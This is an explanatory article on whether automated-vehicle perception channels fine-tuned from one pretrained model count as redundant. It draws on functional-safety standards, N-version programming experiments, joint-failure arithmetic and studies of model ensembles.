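# Can perception channels built on the same pretrained model count as redundant?

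## Redundant channels, common causes and pretrained backbones

A redundant system has more than one part that can do the same job, so the job still gets done when one part fails. Aircraft carry several flight computers for this reason. Designers of automated vehicles apply the principle to perception, the task of turning sensor data into a description of the road, including where the lanes run, which objects are near and whether any of them is a pedestrian. Neural networks do much of this work, and developers usually build them by adapting a model already trained on a very large collection of images. Two perception channels that look separate on a system diagram can therefore start from the same learned weights. If they share errors as a result, the second channel protects against fewer failures than its designers expect.

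### What a redundant channel is for

The entry *channel* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a channel as a set of connected components that initiates a single output. Under this definition, a channel stops being separate where its output joins the outputs of others. For perception, then, a channel is a complete path from sensor input to perception output that can do its task without the other paths. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, counting everything from the sensors to the planning of the car's motion as one channel.

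Sensors can help one another without being redundant. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* repeats a classification by the robotics researcher Durrant-Whyte, in which sources are complementary when they cover different parts of a scene, like two cameras with different fields of view, and redundant when they report on the same target. Sensors also differ in what they can measure. As Fu and colleagues point out, a camera can register the colour of a traffic light and a radar can measure the speed of an object. If the camera fails, the radar cannot supply the colour.

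Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), a blog post from a supplier of driving systems, applies the distinction to the industry's usual practice of fusing cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye calls this complementary sensing, because the single model relies on all the sensors together. Its own design has one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and each must sense every element of the scene. One can tell the two arrangements apart by switching off one channel and checking whether the other still does the whole task.

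Engineers first used redundancy to protect against parts that break. A second computer can take over when the first one breaks, but if a network works as built and still misses a pedestrian, a copy of it will miss the same pedestrian. Fu and colleagues distinguish faults, such as a flipped memory bit or a software deadlock, from "functional insufficiencies", which are shortcomings of the design that appear when nothing has broken, such as a pedestrian detector that is unreliable in rain. They analyzed more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when automated driving ended and a human took over) that companies reported to California for 2021, and found that insufficiencies were the cause five times as often as faults. Redundancy in perception has to deal mostly with insufficiencies, so the channels must make different errors.

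ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the car industry's main standard on malfunctions in electronic systems, defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. If the elements also fail in the same manner, it is a common mode failure. The standard gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors err by similar amounts, the difference stays small and the system doesn't detect the error.

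The same standard lets designers split a demanding safety requirement between redundant elements and hold each element to a lower level of rigour if the elements are sufficiently independent, so a finding of independence saves money. The glossary of Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a trade-press guide to the standard, defines failures as dependent when the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities.

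### Pretraining, backbones and heads

A neural network for images is a chain of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. The constants in those computations are called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Most of the layers form the backbone, which turns raw input into features. Features are numbers that respond to edges and textures in early layers and to wheels, faces or whole objects in later ones. A head is a small part at the end that turns the features into one kind of output, such as boxes around objects or the course of the lane lines. When several heads share one backbone inside a single running network, engineers call that backbone a trunk.

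Pretraining is a first round of training on a broad task. For years the usual dataset was ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people labelled by the objects in them. Its most widely used portion has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of images or more from the web, often with the captions found beside them instead of hand-made labels. The developer saves the resulting weights as a checkpoint, from which further training can start. The pretrained model is the upstream model for any channel derived from this checkpoint.

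In frozen-feature transfer, the developer keeps the backbone's weights fixed and trains only the last layer or a new head on the new task, whereas full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Two channels with the same frozen backbone compute identical features from the same image. If those features are the same for a pedestrian in dark clothes and an empty verge, no head can tell the two apart, and both channels miss the pedestrian. Full fine-tuning can in principle correct this failure, possibly in only one of the channels. How much of the original backbone survives fine-tuning in practice has to be measured by experiment.

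Developers start from a pretrained checkpoint mostly to save money. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate that a person needs 5 to 90 minutes to annotate one driving image, which costs between €0.78 and €22.50 at the German wages they assume. A backbone that already responds to shapes and objects needs far fewer annotated images and less computing time to reach a given accuracy. The advantage shrinks for a developer with abundant labelled data, but few developers have that much for every task, and fewer still can pay for their own web-scale pretraining. Teams working independently may well choose the same checkpoint as a result.

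### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose each of two channels misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either channel reports one. (The car will sometimes brake needlessly, because a false alarm in either channel is enough.) The car misses a pedestrian only when both channels do. If the misses are independent, the joint failure rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

To drop the assumption of independence, let p be the rate at which each channel misses. Score each channel 1 when it misses and 0 when it does not, and let r be the correlation between the two scores over the same pedestrians. Each score has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)). The covariance of the scores is the joint failure rate minus p², and by the definition of correlation it also equals r·p(1−p). Hence

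joint failure rate = p² + r·p(1−p).

With p = 0.001 the formula gives these values:

| Error correlation r | Pedestrians both channels miss, per million | Chance that the second channel misses a pedestrian the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

The values of r are illustrative, though Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations near 0.6 between small image classifiers trained on separate data. For rare failures, r is almost exactly the chance that the second channel fails when the first has failed. At r = 0.6, the second channel catches only 40% of the pedestrians that the first misses. That is still worth having in a car, but the reduction in misses is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 expected from independent channels.

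Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most fields, multiplies the joint rate by eleven here. Gottschalk and colleagues observe that a pair of channels performs roughly as it would if the channels were independent only once r is about as small as p.

They also calculated how this affects testing. Direct statistical proof that a perception system is safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, on their most favourable assumptions (several of which they call ad hoc). Testing two independent subsystems separately would reduce that to about 52 million, but with r = 0.01 the number rises to about 37 billion. They estimate that proving r is low enough would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is one reason why engineers base their arguments about independence on how the channels were built instead of on measurements.

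### Why separately developed versions fail together

Channels can have correlated failures even when they share no parts. Research on N-version programming in software engineering showed this. The method was meant to give programs the redundancy that spare parts give hardware. N teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and a majority vote decides the output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked under what conditions such versions fail independently.

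Their model starts from a population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors; later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, speaks of the difficulty of a demand, which is the easier word. Now draw two versions at random, each without regard to the other. On a given input x both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs that occur in use, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

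joint failure rate = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ, the failure rate of a typical version. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, leaving aside inputs that never occur. In all other cases versions fail together more often than independence predicts, however strictly the teams kept apart.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the condition is picked at random before both are tossed. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.26 because both coins depend on the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

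Differences in how hard pedestrians are to detect have the same effect. Suppose that no channel misses the easiest 99% of pedestrians, and that each channel has a 10% chance of missing each of the remaining 1%, who are half hidden or badly lit. A typical channel still misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. Two channels from unrelated developers both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all pedestrians, or 100 in a million, which is a hundred times the rate if their misses were independent. Matching the two formulas gives r = Var(θ)/(p(1−p)), which is about 0.1 here and comes entirely from the differences between pedestrians.

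The effect is large for voting systems. In one hypothetical population that Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the worst inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. The average version fails twice in 10,000 runs. Keeping majority-vote failures below one in a billion would take 5 versions if they failed independently, but takes 17 under their model. If some inputs cause more than half the population to fail, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to fail on those inputs.

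The formula describes the average over many possible pairs of versions. Eckhardt and Lee stated that two particular versions may fail on entirely separate inputs, and so fail together less often than independent versions would.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The assumption already mattered in practice, because the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs disagreed.

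Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have filtered out faults that the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

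Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

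Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, when less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. The error correlation for this pair is about 0.59, even though their programmers had shared no code. This pair is an extreme case, however. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed on the same input, so individual pairs vary widely around the average.

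Some of the causes look like common student mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong results at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of 0° but not 180°. This second mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed.

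The experiment has limits, most of which Knight and Leveson stated themselves. It covers one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience outside their degrees. A program counted as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, so two programs could count as failing together even if their errors were quite different. These limits do not justify assuming independence by default, but the factor of ten is specific to this problem and should not be applied to others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

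### What a shared backbone could add

The students shared a specification and could consult the same textbooks, but each wrote a program from scratch. Two channels fine-tuned from one checkpoint have much more in common, since most of their weights start out identical. Eckhardt and Lee's formula requires versions to be drawn independently, so it needs a short extension to cover this case.

Let θ_b(x) be the chance that a channel built on backbone b fails on input x, and let θ(x) be the average of this chance over all the backbones a developer might have picked. Two channels on independently chosen backbones fail together at Eckhardt and Lee's rate, p² + Var(θ). For two channels on the same backbone, with everything after the choice of backbone done independently, the rate is

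p² + Var(θ) + the average over inputs of the variance of θ_b(x) between backbones.

The last term cannot be negative, so within this model a shared backbone never helps on average. The term is close to zero if channels have trouble on the same inputs whichever backbone they use, or if fine-tuning erases what was specific to the backbone. It is large when each backbone has its own failures and its channels inherit them.

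In the earlier example, where a typical channel misses a hard pedestrian 10% of the time, the effect of sharing a backbone can vary widely. If the backbone has no influence on which hard pedestrians a channel misses, two channels both miss 100 pedestrians in a million, whether or not they share a backbone. Suppose instead that the backbone completely determines which ones a channel misses, so that for each hard pedestrian, one backbone in ten produces channels that always miss and the other nine produce channels that never do. Two channels on different backbones still both miss 100 in a million, but two on the same backbone both miss 1,000 in a million, as many as one channel alone, so the second channel adds nothing.

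The calculation assumes two channels that do the same job from the same kind of input. If one channel uses a camera and the other a radar, darkness makes the job harder for the camera but hardly affects the radar. The variance of a single difficulty is then replaced by the covariance of two, which may be much smaller or even negative, and a common backbone would matter only as far as it makes the same situations hard for both channels. In either case, testing each channel separately cannot reveal the extra dependence, because a channel with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has that rate whatever the other channel does. How large the added term is for real networks, beyond the failures that separately built channels would share anyway, remains an open question.

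## The view that channels from one upstream model are not redundant

One response to this uncertainty is to treat an upstream model shared by two channels as a common cause of failure, and not to count the channels as redundant until the developer shows that the model's faults do not reach both. Few safety texts mention pretrained weights by name. The view largely applies functional safety, the engineering practice of preventing harm from malfunctions, to a kind of component that its rules were not originally written for.

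### What ISO 26262 requires when a requirement is split

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. ASIL decomposition, its rule for splitting a requirement between redundant elements, requires "sufficient independence" between them. For example, a level D requirement to detect pedestrians could become two level B requirements, one per channel. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that without sufficient independence, both requirements keep the original level.

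A note to ISO's definition of decomposition excludes requirements on random hardware failures. Decomposition relaxes the work required to guard against systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or development and recur whenever the same conditions do. Separate chips and power supplies are therefore not enough to justify it.

Designers establish independence through dependent failure analysis. According to Semiconductor Engineering, this analysis aims to find single events or causes that could defeat a required independence and so violate a safety goal. In its guide for chip designers, *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, the analyst starts from a root cause and looks for the "coupling factors" through which it affects several elements. For two fine-tuned channels, the root cause would be a fault in the checkpoint, and the coupling factor the weights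 both inherit.

However, ISO excludes nominal performance from the part of the standard that covers decomposition and dependent failures. Faults learned in training are functional insufficiencies, which belong to a companion standard, ISO 21448. The advance abstract of the 2019 paper, titled *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems*, offered ways to extend dependent failure analysis to them. Treating a checkpoint as a common cause depends on such an extension.

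### Pretrained models in the newer standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, is a specification for AI in cars that brings together ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to the certification company UL Solutions, developers adapt ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions of AI systems and extend ISO 21448 to deal with insufficiencies, using a causal model to find the root causes. An upstream model fits naturally into such an analysis as a root cause. However, the specification does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

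ISO's draft of August 2024 has a guidance annex with separate headings for architectural redundancy, transfer learning and distillation. No heading in the draft's contents list concerns redundant channels that share an upstream model. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so a later edition could cover such channels.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a worked example of how a developer might apply the specification to a traffic-sign detector for a car with several parallel information channels. The detector's training starts from the weights of a network in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by the lower cost and the similarity of the driving scenes, but the justification does not cover faults that the truck's network might pass on. The example does require independence in verification,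 where people outside the development team have to create the dataset. Applying the same care to the weights would mean checking whether any other channel in the car also descends from the truck's network.

UL's *Intent and key principles* describes UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a claim-based approach with a list of topics that a safety case must address. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. Developers remain free to choose their technology and design, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. But the scope published by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data, so a developer who relies on two channels would have good reason to discuss their common pretraining. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO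 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated driving and therefore recommends UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as complements.

### Why the burden of proof falls on the developer

The argument starts from the premise that faults in a trained model are systematic. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) attributes wrong outputs to insufficiencies in the model that certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose. The same weights and the same input give the same output, so the fault recurs whenever the triggering condition does.

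Channels that copy a pretrained model's weights also copy its faults. Hoovinalli's *'Mind The Gap' Between Redundant Hardware Elements for Functional Safety* describes a similar problem in chips where a comparator checks the outputs of duplicated circuits. If a common cause makes both circuits give the same wrong output, the comparator may not detect the error. Hoovinalli reports that the recommendation for critical uses is to give the second element a different architecture. Where designers have to use identical elements, they can place them far apart on the chip so that heat, mechanical stress and local defects affect them differently. Physical separation does not help against a learned fault, because the fault is in the values of the weights, which are the same in both channels.

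Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce errors on the new task's data and is not designed to remove such faults. If the conditions that trigger a fault are rare or absent in that data, training does little to correct it. Hawkins reused the truck's weights because they were already close to the ones the car needed. Starting close saves training, but it also means the weights may change little and keep many of their faults. Some biases have survived full fine-tuning in experiments, though the argument depends only on the weaker claim that fine-tuning does not target them.

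Testing cannot easily settle whether the channels fail independently either. Suppose two channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and a shared fault causes 1% of each channel's misses. Both channels would then miss the same pedestrian about 11 times in a million. A test with 100,000 separate pedestrians would produce 1.1 joint misses on average, and about a third of such tests would have none. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below 1 in a million, a developer would need about 3 million pedestrians without a single joint miss. Even independent channels would pass that test only one time in twenty, since their joint rate is 1 in a million. These figures also assume that the conditions that trigger the shared fault are as common in the test as on the road. A condition nobody has thought of may be missing from the test altogether.

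Gottschalk and colleagues measured high error correlations, which are another reason not to assume independence by default. They cautioned, however, that their findings do not directly apply to physically different sensors such as camera and radar.

None of these steps proves that two particular channels will fail together. They support a default, and the case for requiring the developer to show independence rests on the consequences of a wrong decision. If an assessor wrongly accepts independence, both channels are developed less rigorously and the car lacks the protection that was supposed to make up for it. Wrongly rejecting independence leads to extra expense and delay. Wrongly accepting it is more serious when a company also uses independence to reduce test driving, as Mobileye does. The developer is also best placed to know the channels' lineage and to test the upstream model.

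In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) concluded that an obstacle detector for freight trains based only on machine learning cannot reach the hazard rate tolerated at the required safety level. They proposed using two channels and recommended building one with conventional image processing and no AI, to make the channels independent. They did not accept different construction as sufficient evidence of independence and also required a statistical test.

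### The shared model in a fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that produce it. Put "both channels miss the pedestrian" at the top. Below it is an AND gate with two branches, "channel A misses" and "channel B misses", because both must happen. Under each branch is an OR gate with two possible causes, an error of the channel's own and "the upstream model misrepresents the input". This last event appears in both branches, but it is one event. If it occurs, both branches are true. Writing U for the upstream event and A and B for the channels' own errors,

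(U or A) and (U or B) = U or (A and B).

So the upstream event can cause the top event by itself, while the channels' own errors must coincide to cause it. The two barriers shown on the system diagram act as only one against the upstream event.

Suppose each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and 1 in 10 of those misses comes from an upstream event that makes both channels fail. That event has a probability of 0.0001. Each channel's own errors have a probability of about 0.0009, and they coincide with probability 0.0009², or 0.81 in a million. Both channels therefore miss the same pedestrian about 101 times in a million, or roughly 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than if all their misses were independent (1 in a million).

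Almost all of the joint rate now comes from the upstream event, so making that event less likely is more useful than improving the individual channels or adding another on the same upstream model. Halving the event's probability nearly halves the joint rate. Halving each channel's own errors lowers the joint rate only from 100.8 to 100.2 in a million, and adding a third channel lowers it to about 100.

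The figure of 1 in 10 is illustrative. The tree may also overstate the effect of the upstream event, because it assumes that a misrepresented input always makes both channels fail, when fine-tuning may have corrected one of them. A joint rate of 101 in a million does not by itself show that the channels share an upstream model, because the earlier example with half-hidden and badly lit pedestrians gave almost the same rate for channels from unrelated developers.

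### Common causes in a study of four Level 4 architectures

In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) included common causes of failure in models of whole driving systems. They compared four designs for a highway system at Level 4, where the car drives without human supervision within defined conditions. One design runs three complete channels and takes a majority vote. The others combine a main driving system with monitoring and a fallback that can stop the car.

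Each complex subsystem in the models fails at a rate of once per 100,000 hours. In the baseline, common-cause failures, which affect two or more subsystems at once, account for 12.5% of this rate. Drago and colleagues assumed that simple parts such as voters fail only independently. They then varied the common-cause share from 5% to 20%, although their text implies an upper end of 15%.

A larger share of common-cause failures lengthened the mean time to failure, but only slightly for a voting design whose healthy channels often disagreed. The ranking of the designs did not change, and the proportions of runs that ended safely and unsafely barely changed.

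Much of this result, which seems to contradict the fault tree, follows from how the model divides up failures. If λ is a subsystem's failure rate and c the common-cause share, individual failures occur at a rate proportional to λ(1−c) and common-cause failures at a rate proportional to λc. Drago and colleagues explain that as c rises, individual failures drop by more than common-cause failures increase. With three subsystems and one shared process at rate λc, for instance, the total is 3λ(1−c) + λc, or λ(3−2c), which falls as c rises because one shared event replaces several separate ones. Mean time to failure also counts a safe stop as a failure, so a longer time does not mean the car is safer.

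The study by Drago and colleagues gives no reason to think that a shared checkpoint is harmless, partly because its model represents learned faults poorly. The model's failures occur at a constant rate and are permanent, and 70% of them silence the subsystem in the baseline. A learned fault lasts only as long as the scene that triggers it, and the channel keeps producing plausible output throughout. The closest event in the study is a "bad majority", where faulty channels agree on an unsafe output and win the vote. A common upstream model would make that agreement more likely, but Drago and colleagues did not vary its likelihood. They took their parameter values from preliminary estimates and an industry working group, and did not validate the results against real systems.

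### Identical components as redundancy

Some published guidance recommends the arrangement that this view rejects. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, proposes running several identical AI components and accepting a result only if they agree. The stated purpose is to tolerate faulty or hostile hardware and AI components that behave unpredictably on data unlike their training data. The pattern lists higher operating cost and slower execution as drawbacks, but not shared faults.

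The pattern suits the hardware part of that purpose. One of CSIRO's examples is Tesla's driving computer, in which two AI chips have to agree. If one chip makes a calculation error, the outputs differ and the system can react. But if both chips run the same network on the same image, they will agree on a learned error just as they would on a correct answer. The consensus rule then passes the error on, and the agreement makes it look confirmed.

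Doran (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, distinguishes two purposes of redundancy. Two identical classifiers with the same training data can check that a calculation ran correctly, whereas diversity is the usual defence against common-mode and other systematic failures. Two channels fine-tuned from one checkpoint fall between these cases. Their outputs can differ, so comparing them may catch some learned errors, but it will miss any faults that both channels retain from the checkpoint.

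### How much sharing is too much

The main objection to this view is that every pair of channels shares something. Two networks from unrelated companies still operate in the same fog, and their developers may have used the same public images, annotation rules or network designs. If any common element disqualified a pair, no car would have redundant perception. ISO asks only for "sufficient" independence, and its definition of decomposition sets no numerical threshold.

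Defenders of the view can reply that a checkpoint, unlike fog, is a specific object that the developer chose and could have replaced. A checkpoint also fits ISO's definition of a common cause. The reply works well for two channels with the same frozen backbone. It is less clear whether it works for two backbones trained separately on the same images, or for one distilled from the other, because these channels share no weights but may still have acquired the same faults.

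The fault tree can be used as one way to set a threshold. If a safety target allows 1 joint miss in 100,000 and each channel misses 1 in 1,000, the upstream event may cause at most about 0.9% of each channel's misses. If the target is 1 in a million, the upstream event may cause none. The acceptable amount of sharing depends on the target and the channels' miss rates, so a rule based only on whether channels share an upstream model will be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

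A rule that is too strict can even waste effort. Suppose the only alternative upstream model is weaker, and a channel built on it misses 1 pedestrian in 100, while a channel built on the better model misses 1 in 1,000. If their failures were fully independent, the two channels would both miss 10 pedestrians in a million. Two channels built on the better model would both miss 101 if the upstream event causes 10% of their misses, but only 11 if it causes 1%. Using the weaker model for one channel would therefore cut joint misses about tenfold in the first case but hardly at all in the second. The developer can't tell which case applies from a record of the channels' lineage, and has to estimate how often the actual channels fail together.

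## The view that measured joint failures matter more than ancestry

If a developer can estimate how often two channels fail together, an assessor could judge redundancy by that estimate and ignore whether the channels share a pretrained model. A shared model would then be one possible cause of joint failures among many, and its benefits would sometimes justify the risk. The case for this view is that a strong shared model makes every channel more accurate, that different tasks, sensors and fine-tuning data make the channels' errors less alike, and that one repair to the shared model can improve all the channels. The view's weak point is that it depends on an accurate estimate of joint failures.

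### Trading independence for accuracy

Take two channels on one strong backbone. Each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the other channel misses a tenth of the same pedestrians, so both miss 1 in 10,000. Now replace them with channels on two separate, weaker backbones, each of which misses 1 in 100. Even with fully independent misses, the weaker pair does no better. The joint-failure formula gives the following values, all of them illustrative:

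| Backbones | Each channel misses | Error correlation | Pedestrians both miss, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, shared | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.1 | 100 |
| Two weaker | 1 in 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two weaker | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 199 |
| Two weaker | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1,090 |
| Two strong | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 11 |

If the weaker pair's errors have a correlation of only 0.01, both of its channels fail together twice as often as those of the pair that shares a pretrained model. The shared pair is also safer when the sun blinds a camera or a computer breaks, because its remaining channel misses a tenth as many pedestrians as the weaker pair's.

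The last row shows that if a second backbone of equal quality exists, using it cuts joint misses about ninefold. The argument for sharing therefore holds only if the best backbone is meaningfully better than the next best.

### Evidence that strength can outweigh difference

Pretraining can make a large difference to driving. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested camera-based driving networks in conditions absent from their training data. One network succeeded 57.2% of the time on average with an ordinary feature extractor, and between 84.0% and 88.5% with features from one of three large pretrained models. But since all three brought similar gains, two channels might each have a strong backbone without sharing one. (The best of the three took over two seconds per decision, which rules it out on the road.)

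The gains are also uneven. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) found that features from a pretrained model of 3D geometry helped when the camera's pitch or height changed, but helped less when the camera moved a metre along the car's length. A rival method trained on synthetic viewpoints did better under every change.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) compared the benefits of stronger members and more varied members in ensembles of image classifiers, which average the outputs of several networks. They trained 574 ensembles, many with a training objective that also rewarded members for disagreeing. The reward improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks but made 61% of those of large networks worse. Large networks are right and confident on most images, where added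 disagreement can only do harm. In a further comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, mixing network designs of similar accuracy helped slightly, while choosing stronger networks helped far more, even though the stronger networks agreed with each other more.

These results probably overstate the harm from diversity for a car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian. If one network starts to miss a pedestrian that the other still detects, the average of the two may be wrong, but the car still brakes. Abe and colleagues also did not compare ensemble members with and without a common checkpoint, so their results cannot show how much harm sharing one does.

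Gottschalk and colleagues found that when two small networks trained on separate halves of the data instead of the same half, their error correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.58 on handwritten letters and from 0.73 to 0.66 on small photographs. Average accuracy also fell, from 91.2% to 89.7% on the letters and from 72.3% to 66.1% on the photographs. According to the joint-failure formula, both networks failed on about 6.5% of the letters either way, while their joint failure rate on the photographs rose from 22% to 26%. The formula assumes that the two networks are equally accurate. The drop in accuracy is also odd, since every network trained on half the data. Still, a developer who looked only at correlation would have chosen separate halves in both cases, with no benefit on the letters and more joint failures on the photographs.

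### How channels from one backbone come apart

Training after the shared checkpoint can change which inputs a channel gets wrong. In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network to recognise objects in pictures of several styles. They fine-tuned some copies directly on this task and trained others on a different image collection first. On a style absent from the fine-tuning data, a directly fine-tuned copy and a copy with the extra training failed on different pictures more often than two copies of the same kind did, and the difference lasted throughout fine-tuning.

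The practical gain was small. Across five image benchmarks, averaging the predictions of copies prepared in different ways gave 67.8% accuracy, against 67.2% for copies that all started directly from ImageNet. Ramé and colleagues themselves say that a shared starting point limits how different the models can become.

Giving the channels different tasks may make them more independent. One could draw boxes around objects while the other marks which parts of the road are free. But each must still be able to reveal a pedestrian on its own, or the two are complementary, not redundant.

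Using different sensors is the most promising way to make channels differ, because the channels no longer start from the same input. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated this by showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from different directions. This lowered correlation more efficiently than their other methods, but not enough to make the networks behave as if independent. Real sensors differ much more than these views do. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a radar that keeps measuring distance while sunlight blinds the camera. It also lists faults that defeat this kind of diversity, such as software that freezes or delays data before the system combines it, and calibration errors that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. These faults are unrelated to pretrained weights, which supports the view that ancestry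 deserves no special status.

### One repair for several channels

Suppose engineers discover that a backbone responds poorly to people in wheelchairs. If two channels use it, the engineers can improve the backbone once and fine-tune both channels again. With unrelated backbones, they would have to find and correct the weakness twice.

Some improvements to a pretrained model carry over after fine-tuning, but others largely do not. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) found that fully fine-tuned object detectors consistently performed better when they started from networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images than when they started from standard networks. But Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that models made robust on ImageNet lost that robustness when fully fine-tuned to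 classify small photographs. For language models, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that attempts to reduce bias before fine-tuning were mostly ineffective, because the fine-tuning data had a much greater influence.

The repair argument is also in tension with the argument that channels diverge after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes a channel enough to remove inherited faults, it may also remove an inherited repair. If repairs reliably reach every channel, faults probably do too, including any that the repair introduces. Repairs also help only with faults that somebody has found, so they cannot prevent the first failure in which both channels miss a pedestrian.

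### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Miss rates and pairwise error correlations determine the joint failure rate for two channels, but not for three or more. Suppose each of three channels misses 1,000 pedestrians in a million, and any two of them both miss 100. If every pair misses the same 100, the joint failure rate is 100 in a million. If each pair misses a separate 100, the three channels never all miss the same pedestrian, and the joint failure rate is zero. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

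Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general result and applied it to 67 language models from 21 providers. Many services send a question to several models and choose one of the answers, for example by vote. No such method can be right when every model is wrong, so the all-wrong rate limits its accuracy. Chen objected to the common practice of reporting average pairwise correlation instead of this rate.

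His explanation resembles the fault tree for a shared upstream model. Suppose a proportion π of questions defeats every model, and on the others each model fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m models fail is then

π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change π. A standard statistical model fitted only to pairwise correlations predicts instead that the rate at which all the models are wrong together keeps falling towards zero, so its error grows with the number of models.

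The data in the June 2026 version seemed to show this. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen took the excess as a sign of failures common to the whole pool.

### The audit that removed the failures

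Chen's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), carries a correction from September. An audit traced all 17 questions to errors in the evaluation. One involved a truncated answer, and the other 16 involved defective grading. Some reference answers, such as "864 inches²", had a form that no response could match. The corrected count is 0 of 330. The best single model's accuracy, 83.6% in June, is now 98.8%.

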